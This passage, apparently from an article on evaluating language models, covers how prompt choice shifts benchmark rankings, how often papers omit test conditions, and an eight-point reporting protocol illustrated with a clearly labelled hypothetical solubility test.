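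Four of the twelve models came first in at least one set-up, but two of them won only one set-up each, by one question and by three. Mixtral-8x7b ranked eleventh in the reference set-up and first in another, but it never scored above 66.1%, so it must have come first because the stronger models' scores fell sharply. Its first place is therefore better evidence about that set-up than about Mixtral.

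The choice of prompt affects rankings less when models' scores are far apart. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared three prompts and found that a model's overall score typically varied by 0.034, about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. Models in the middle, where scores were close, often changed rank, while the strong and weak groups stayed apart. A new prompt may erase a two-point lead but probably not a 20-point one.

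### A reporting protocol

Published evaluations often leave out details that readers need to judge these problems. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to extract test conditions from thousands of papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. They cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that 49.1% gave the exact prompt. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

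A report on a scientific benchmark should include:

1. **The purpose.** State whether the score estimates typical or maximum performance, and how many methods and attempts the tester tried.
2. **Both settings.** Where solved examples exist, run the same questions with and without them.
3. **The full prompts.** Publish them with the extraction program, any judge prompt, the model version and the reasoning effort. In *simple-evals*, o3-mini scored 67.6% on GPQA at low effort and 77.2% at high effort.
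4. **Separate examples.** Draw examples, and choose between prompts, from questions outside the test. Aali and colleagues write that their programs never saw the test questions. But they list 448 GPQA questions for finding and choosing examples and 446 for the test, and the whole set has only 448, so the two must overlap.
5. **Several sets of examples.** Report the average and the spread over at least five sets.
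6. **Paired intervals.** Give a confidence interval for the difference between settings, calculated question by question.
7. **Dates.** Give the model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the test and the date when each answer first became public.
8. **The user's information.** List what a real user would know that the prompt leaves out, and anything in the prompt that a user would not have.

For a made-up test on 200 new solubility questions, the main entries might read: "We measured typical performance, with one attempt per question. The model scored 71.0% zero-shot. Its 5-shot score was 75.5%, averaged over five sets of examples (range 73.0% to 78.0%). The paired difference was 4.5 points (95% interval 0.6 to 8.4). All solubility measurements were first published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Users would also have melting points, which the prompts left out."
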